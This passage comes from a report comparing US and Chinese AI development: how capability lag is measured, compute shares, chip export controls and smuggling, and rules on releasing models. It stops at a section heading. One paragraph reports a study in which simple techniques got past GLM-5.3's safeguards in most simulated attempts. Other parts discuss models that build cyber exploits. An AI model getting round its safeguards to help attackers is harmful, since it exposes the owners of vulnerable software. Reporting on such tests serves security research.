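# Unequal legal, compute and research burdens in national AI development, and their strategic effects

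## What differs between countries, and how a lead is measured

A handful of countries develop the most capable AI systems, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. Developers in these countries differ in the chips and electricity they can obtain, the laws they must obey, and the safety research and testing they pay for. Each difference can speed up or slow down the building and release of powerful systems, and so change the countries' relative positions.

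A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can download and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access. The leader is the country or developer with the most capable systems, and the follower is the one behind it. On most measures of capability today, the United States leads and China follows.

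### Three burdens

A law's formal burden is what it requires, and its effective burden is the delay and cost it causes in practice. The effective burden can be lighter or heavier than the formal one. A strict statute that nobody enforces places little burden on a developer, while a short order can take a finished product off the market. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two top models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, so citizens lost it too, even though the restriction had not applied to them. Within days the Beijing company Z.ai released a competing open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

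*Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The research burden is the safety work a developer does before and after release, and much of it is voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber exploits without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 has similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.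 These results call for some caution because Anthropic was testing a competitor. Z.ai also took some precautions, and in August it was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The burdens overlap because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*, serving customers, improving models and making them safer all use the same chips. Compute used for safety is therefore unavailable for the other two, and a developer short of chips gives up more progress for the same amount of safety work.

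### Lag and catch-up time

"Six months behind" can mean two things. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The two differ in Gan's model. If China is where the United States was six months ago, it would need twelve months to catch up if the United States stopped.

The reason is diffusion, the passage of knowledge and capability from leader to follower. Suppose the follower advances by a fixed amount *a* each month through its own research, while diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G*. As long as the follower keeps pace with a moving leader, the gap and the monthly progress from diffusion stay constant, and the lag is *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy, so the follower slows toward the speed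 of its own research alone. The gap reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. It is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing, and it is 2 at *u* = 3.9, where diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

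The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. Gan worked backwards from them to the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. That share is sensitive to the lag. With catch-up time held at twelve months, a four-month lag implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag implies 58%. Published estimates of the actual lag vary about as widely as those two lags. No leading country has halted, so nobody has observed a catch-up time, and the estimates below all measure the lag.

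### Four ways of being ahead

People who call a country "ahead in AI" may mean that its laboratories have the strongest model, that it offers the public the strongest model, that its models have the most users, or that its armed forces were the first to use a capability. A country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another.

Outsiders see little of what laboratories hold internally. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public while defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before releasing it to the public. A long review before release can widen the gap between internal and public models without weakening a country's laboratories, so the country's public lead may shrink while its internal lead does not. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable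 5.2 set a record for public models in November 2026, scoring 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale.

Adoption looks different depending on whether it is measured by use or by revenue. The hosting company Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts this at twice the volume OpenAI was selling directly to software developers at the end of March. The dates differ and not every model on Fireworks is Chinese, but the volume is large. By revenue, Chinese firms are far behind. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Price explains part of the difference, and so does openness,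 since a user who downloads the weights need not pay the developer per use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, one long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

There is little public evidence on which country first puts an AI model to military use. The closest case is an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the firm Dream had found open-source AI agents at work in the attack. Axios mentions it among hackers' experiments, and hacking is at best related to military use, but the attackers did not need a closed frontier model. An army that quickly adopts an ordinary model can be the first to use AI in the field even if its country trails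 on every benchmark.

Which country leads also depends on the measure in broader comparisons. According to Caixin Global's (2026) digest of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the United States leads in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment, while China leads in publications and robots.

### How large the gap is, and who is counting

Assessments of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, differed sharply. The model ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says it "all but erased" the American lead. After testing it on hacking, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it significantly below the latest frontier models (*UK AISI /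 CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts it 95 days behind at launch.

Raschka's method is the simplest of those in use. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The same calculation gave 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The figure rose by 29 days because no better open model came out in between. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open model comes out, so it depends partly on the date of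 the calculation.

The gap is also between open and closed models, which is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI notes that the two are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier is closed. In Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the best Chinese one.

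For cybersecurity the estimate is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry uses a version of the ECI for hacking tasks. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scores 160, which falls between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Counting back from October, when the closed frontier had reached 171, gives the six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores rest on only a few tests. Here too, the estimate depends on the date from which one counts back. Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 by mid-August, and counting from then would give roughly four to five months.

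A follower's score almost never exactly equals a leader's, so the lag between them has to be estimated. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, lists three ways to do this: match the follower to the next frontier model above it, match it to the next one below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and compare those. Scaling01 prefers the curves because matching to a single model overstates or understates the lag.

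The choice of statistical rule can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier in general capability by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Since ECI scores carry error, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out on top in at least 5% of the samples, which favors the open model. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the average lag to six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the frontier's rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count, gives a rough estimate of nearly seven months, close to the result under the stricter rule. An older comparison of the best American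 and Chinese models, with data from 2023 to about the end of 2025, gave a mean lag of seven months and a range of four to fourteen.

The choice of task probably matters most. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model, released in June, to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking. Behind those summaries lie very uneven results (all figures are percentages):

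| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building browser exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

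Every model scores near the maximum in maths, so the test no longer separates leaders from followers. CAISI built the software test PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In May, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of them unpublished. The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though it treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about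 photographs of furniture assembly.

Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. This can be consistent with a lag of several months, because the percentage measures a difference in scores rather than time, and it changes with the scale. For example, the 8 ECI points above are about 5% of a frontier score near 158, but American laboratories took about half a year to gain them.

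Cloutier and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of benchmarks can be used to track the gap over the years, because developers train towards a test until it no longer distinguishes between models. They divide AI development into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, each with its own tests. In each era, a closed laboratory jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes in half the time it took in the era before. On this view, a small gap in 2026 is weak evidence that the gap will be small in 2027, because a new technique could reopen it.

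None of the figures in months covers models that a laboratory keeps entirely to itself. The ExploitBench row shows how much that could matter, since GLM-5.2 trails the publicly available GPT-5.5 by 19 points but trails Mythos Preview, which most people could not use, by 36. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason, and also because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The estimates could also be too high, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and Chinese developers may have unreleased models of their own. The best Chinese models probably trail the public American frontier by three to eight months, but nobody outside the laboratories can say with any confidence how far apart the internal models are.

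### From burdens to consequences

The burdens affect this lag by slowing a country down. Fewer chips mean slower training and fewer experiments. Pre-release review (any filing, test or government access required before public release) delays a finished model's release, though the laboratory can still use the model in the meantime. Safety research takes compute and staff from capability research. A follower can recover some lost speed by learning from the leader, for instance by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

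Relative speed affects how developers behave. In August 2026, Axios reported that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories continued theirs. Whether a close rival makes a developer careless, or a distant one makes it gamble, depends on assumptions stated explicitly in race models, which are mathematical models of such contests. Speed also affects norms, because foreign buyers who adopt the AI models that arrive first or cost least also adopt their safeguards, or lack of them.

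Harm depends more directly on the lag. AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools without the safeguards. Defenders had about five months after Mythos Preview. A shorter lag leaves less time to prepare, including for people in countries that built neither model.

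## Chips, electricity and export controls

Compute is the easiest of the three burdens to measure, because companies have to make, ship and power physical chips. It is also the burden one country has most openly tried to increase for another. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips China can buy.

### How chips become capability

In a training run, tens of thousands of chips pass data through a model and adjust its parameters to improve its performance. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. Before committing to such a run, researchers test ideas in many smaller ones, so a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas at once and drop the bad ones sooner. Answering users' requests with the finished model, called inference, also takes chips. This leaves fewer for research but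 brings in money to buy more.

Training and serving a model strain different parts of a chip. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed. Serving starts with processing the user's prompt, which also takes a lot of arithmetic. The chip then generates the reply piece by piece and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so memory speed becomes the limit.

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips. The unit can mislead because it ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes it as arguably better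 than an H100 at serving models to users.

### Counting China's share

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also gives two other figures, 5% and 15%, but the three figures for China measure different things.

The 10% figure measures compute located in China, which Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic chip production. The 5% figure measures ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. The 15% figure is older and comes from a sample. In May 2025 Epoch AI added up the large computing clusters it knew of and found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the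 Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because the data cover China poorly. However, undiscovered American clusters would lower China's share, and China's share of ownership has fallen over time.

Smuggling explains most of the gap between 5% and 10%. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, 5.5% of a world total near 22 million. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to about 8.5%. The location figure is almost a year newer and uses different records, which could account for the rest of the gap.

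These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk included them and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 900,000 come from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and just over 1 million from rented chips. The rental figure is the least certain. A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models.

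| What the figure measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up since 2022, Chinese-made ones included | about 10% | 72% |
| Who owned chips at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | just over 5% | over 70% (five largest companies alone) |
| Large clusters known in May 2025 | 15% | about 75% |
| What Chinese companies can use, rented chips included | about 14% | no figure |

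ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use distant rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to them. This objection seems weak, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips inside one data centre, and the researchers' distance from the chips matters little.

By location, all other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Germany, Japan and France used to be strong in supercomputing, but they play marginal roles in AI, according to Epoch AI's cluster data. Several countries plan to catch up. The same data include planned one-gigawatt projects in India (2027) and France (2028), and a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (around 2030) that would be larger than any site running today.

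### Chip factories and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. China has trouble making either.

US rules bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made by foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and American and allied rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The leading Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, therefore makes less dense chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

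Memory is the tighter limit for now. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack memory dies. HBM and advanced packaging held back chip production worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their export in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

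Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has adapted its products to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will be a version intended for reading prompts, which uses slower, ordinary memory. Another 430,000 will use old stocks of foreign HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025, and about 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 will use HBM made in China.

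Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year, each far more powerful than Huawei's. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's memory makers are expanding fast, and Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold between 2026 and 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Even if Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, fewer than Nvidia is making now.

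Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and its next will join 8,192. Such a system needs software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips to perform well, and Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

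### What the same compute costs in Inner Mongolia and Georgia

The Horinger data centre shows the drawbacks of relying on these chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its size from satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch AI's cluster data gives compute, power and cost figures for one of the American sites, OpenAI and Microsoft's project near Atlanta, but all three are rough and date from the planning stage.

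| | Horinger | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the figures | operating, August 2026 | planned for 2026 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 680,000 |
| Power | 170 MW | 700 MW |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $13 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $19,000 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 1.0 kW |

Horinger's cost covers the whole data centre while Atlanta's covers only hardware, so the fourfold difference in cost is somewhat too large. Horinger's power figure leaves out cooling and other overheads, so the twofold difference in power is, if anything, too small. Epoch AI also guessed Atlanta's chip count from its power supply, so the power ratio partly reflects an assumption about power per chip. As a check, Epoch AI's early entry for Colossus 2, which starts from announced chip numbers, gives 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent.

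Prices of individual chips show the same pattern. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Per dollar, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic as the Ascend but about the same memory speed, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller when chips are used to generate a model's replies.

A building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 will be even worse value. Epoch AI projects that it will add 37,000 H100-equivalents for $5.1 billion and 135 MW, or $138,000 and 3.6 kW each. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has less arithmetic power than its older 910C, which reportedly used many dies made by TSMC. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller because SMIC produces too many defective large ones.

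Cheap electricity cannot make up for this. McGuire counts electricity generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States. But at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of power for one H100-equivalent costs about $1,500 at Horinger and $700 at Atlanta, so China would have to pay about half the American price to break even on electricity. Five years of free power at Horinger would save about $7,400 per H100-equivalent, an eighth of the difference in capital cost. To match Atlanta's cost per unit, Horinger would need a subsidy covering three-quarters of its construction and hardware bill. The Chinese state does build on a large scale. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national programme, "East Data, West Computing", that aimed for 300 exaflops of capacity (300 billion billion operations per second) in 2025. Such a programme can pay for buildings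 and power lines, but it would still need a supply of chips.

For an American developer, the date of the grid connection matters more than the price of power. Suppose Atlanta's $13 billion of hardware loses its value evenly over five years. If the installed chips sat idle for six months waiting for electricity, $1.3 billion would be wasted, more than the cost of two years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Neither country clearly builds faster. Horinger's first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, while the plan for Atlanta was 700 MW within 18 months.

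### What each export control closed

Export controls require a company to get government permission before it supplies listed goods abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US controls on chips, and each version left gaps.

| Date | What changed | What China could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
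| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | H20, with little arithmetic power but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM | Stacks already in storage |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Rented chips abroad |
| January 2026 | Loosening: case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | H200, under conditions |
| November 2026 | Licence for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Smaller rentals, some exempt uses |

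The early rules set technical thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to fall just below them. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the originals, in the year before BIS restricted them. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 rule's worldwide licence requirement, which depends on where the buyer has its headquarters. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still need licences for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

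The United States has also eased some controls. It lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, check customers and remote access, and certify that American buyers have enough supply. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because nobody had confirmed the orders.

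Chinese companies could rent advanced chips for much longer than they could buy them. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

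The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

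A few hundred chips are enough for experiments and for serving a modest number of users, but far too few for a frontier training run. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions from the rule: the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are not covered, and companies with US headquarters can ship to the five added countries without a licence if they report monthly. Early signs suggest the effective burden is large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the chip analysts' figures, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business was delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. The analysts expect Chinese laboratories to train at home and serve users from abroad.

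Enforcement of export controls depends on diplomacy as well as on the wording of the rules. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

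### How many chips smugglers brought in

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 (10,000 to several hundred thousand). For all smuggling through 2025, ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) and Epoch AI's is 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). The agreement between these two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on the CNAS method.

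Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Court cases and press reports about chips leaving the legal supply chain gave a median of 530,000, and reports about the market inside China gave 700,000. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 chips, though most of those allegations have not yet been proven in court. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips.

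Trade statistics are a separate check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis now says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1 kW per H100, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's count is from almost a year later. Smuggling on that scale would have supplied more than half of China's compute at the end of 2025, equal to only about 7% of the world total.

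### Whether the controls work

McGuire argues that export controls are constraining China's AI development. By his figures, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and, based on Huawei's published plans, will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly, in his view, because the Chinese companies could not get chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint. McGuire also calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

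McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025, but he was right that they would make little difference. His deliberately generous case assumed 800,000 chips, twice his central estimate, and Epoch AI later concluded that Huawei had made that many. Even so, Huawei's output in 2026 is expected to be under 4% of Nvidia's, close to what that case predicted.

The argument against the controls is that they give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China while official Nvidia exports were on hold. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find and help fix faults in its software, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company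 Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

Slow and leaky export controls may have combined the drawbacks of strict controls and no controls, since they warned China of the danger without cutting off its supply. IFP's *The H20 Problem* points out that Huawei stockpiled restricted parts before the rules applied, and that DeepSeek trained leading models on chips it had bought legally because restrictions came late.

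The disagreement depends on whether Huawei lacks customers or parts. At present it lacks parts, above all memory, and Chinese chip designers want more HBM than domestic factories can supply. A ban on Nvidia chips sends Huawei more orders than it can fill, so it reduces China's compute now. The controls on manufacturing equipment limit how quickly Huawei can make up the loss. So on quantity, the evidence supports McGuire, at least until 2030. The opposing argument about software is stronger, because software improves through use even when chips are scarce. It is hard to say how much of that improvement the controls caused, because China was building its own chip industry years before the AI boom, and Beijing's limits on the H20 suggest that it would favour Huawei anyway. McGuire dismisses those limits as a negotiating tactic.

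### From a compute gap to a time lag

If a country's AI capability depended only on its total compute, China would reach today's American level once its compute had grown 7.2-fold, the present ratio of American to Chinese compute (72% to 10%). If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln(7.2)/ln(*g*) years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing power sold at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which gives a lag of 2.2 years. Growth of 3.3 times a year would give 1.7 years.

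The measured lag is three to eight months. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, that lag corresponds to a compute ratio between 1.3 and 1.8, so something must reduce the effect of a sevenfold compute advantage to less than twofold.

Rented chips do part of it. ChinaTalk's million H100-equivalents abroad add about 5 percentage points to China's 10%. A larger part probably comes from what the chips are doing. The American total includes chips that choose advertisements for Google and Meta, serve hundreds of millions of users and run other companies' software. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and its laboratory DeepMind gets only some of it. Chinese developers have much smaller businesses to serve, and when they publish a model's weights, hosting companies elsewhere run it on their own chips. Nobody has published the share of compute that each country spends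 on research and training. If China's share were twice the American one, the ratio would halve again:

| Assumption | Compute ratio | Lag at 2.5× growth | Lag at 3.3× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in each country | 7.2 | 26 months | 20 months |
| Chips rented abroad added to China's | 4.8 | 21 months | 16 months |
| China also spends twice the share on research and training | 2.4 | 11 months | 9 months |

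That leaves a few months unexplained. Part of the explanation is that no laboratory controls all of its country's compute. American compute is divided among several competing developers who repeat much of one another's work, although the same is true in China. The rest is that a follower who knows which method worked can skip most of the failed experiments the leader had to run. Published research and distillation both reduce the compute a follower needs.

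The sevenfold gap affects how much work a country's AI can do more than how well its best model scores. A single copy of a Chinese model may perform like an American one from six months earlier, but the United States can run many more copies at once, for paying customers or for its own research. China would be further behind without foreign chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 is 26 times Huawei's, and by the same formula that ratio alone would mean a lag of about three years.

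## Rules on releasing a model

Once a developer has trained a model, it still has to get the model to users, and governments differ in what they demand at that point. Imagine that a local company in each country releases the same closed model. It took slightly more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and is among the best in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its developer earns several billion dollars a year. The main rules would treat the release as follows:

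| | United States | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of it first | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | European Commission | Internet regulator | Science ministry |
| What the tests cover | Hacking, perhaps other security risks | Large-scale ("systemic") risks | Mostly forbidden content | Safety risks over the model's life |
| Wait before release | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None | Until the regulator accepts the filing | None |
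| Who can stop it | Commerce Department | European Commission | Internet regulator | Science ministry |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation in California; prison under export law | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 10 million yuan, suspension | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### The United States

Under federal law, the developer has no general duty to tell anyone about the model. The nearest thing to a rule is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). It directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom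 the two sides choose together. The public may wait longer. The order creates no penalty and expressly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the administration has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log its use in detail and limit its employees' access. Open models are exempt, so the imagined developer could avoid the review by publishing the weights,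 although anyone could then remove the safeguards. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the exemption also leaves out the leading Chinese models, because the framework relies on cooperation with domestic developers.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. A month later, sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether a developer under review may share its model with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain's AISI, which often tests American models before release. After a nonprofit sued, the administration agreed in September to hand over documents about the framework, but it then withheld the key ones, according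 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Two releases in June

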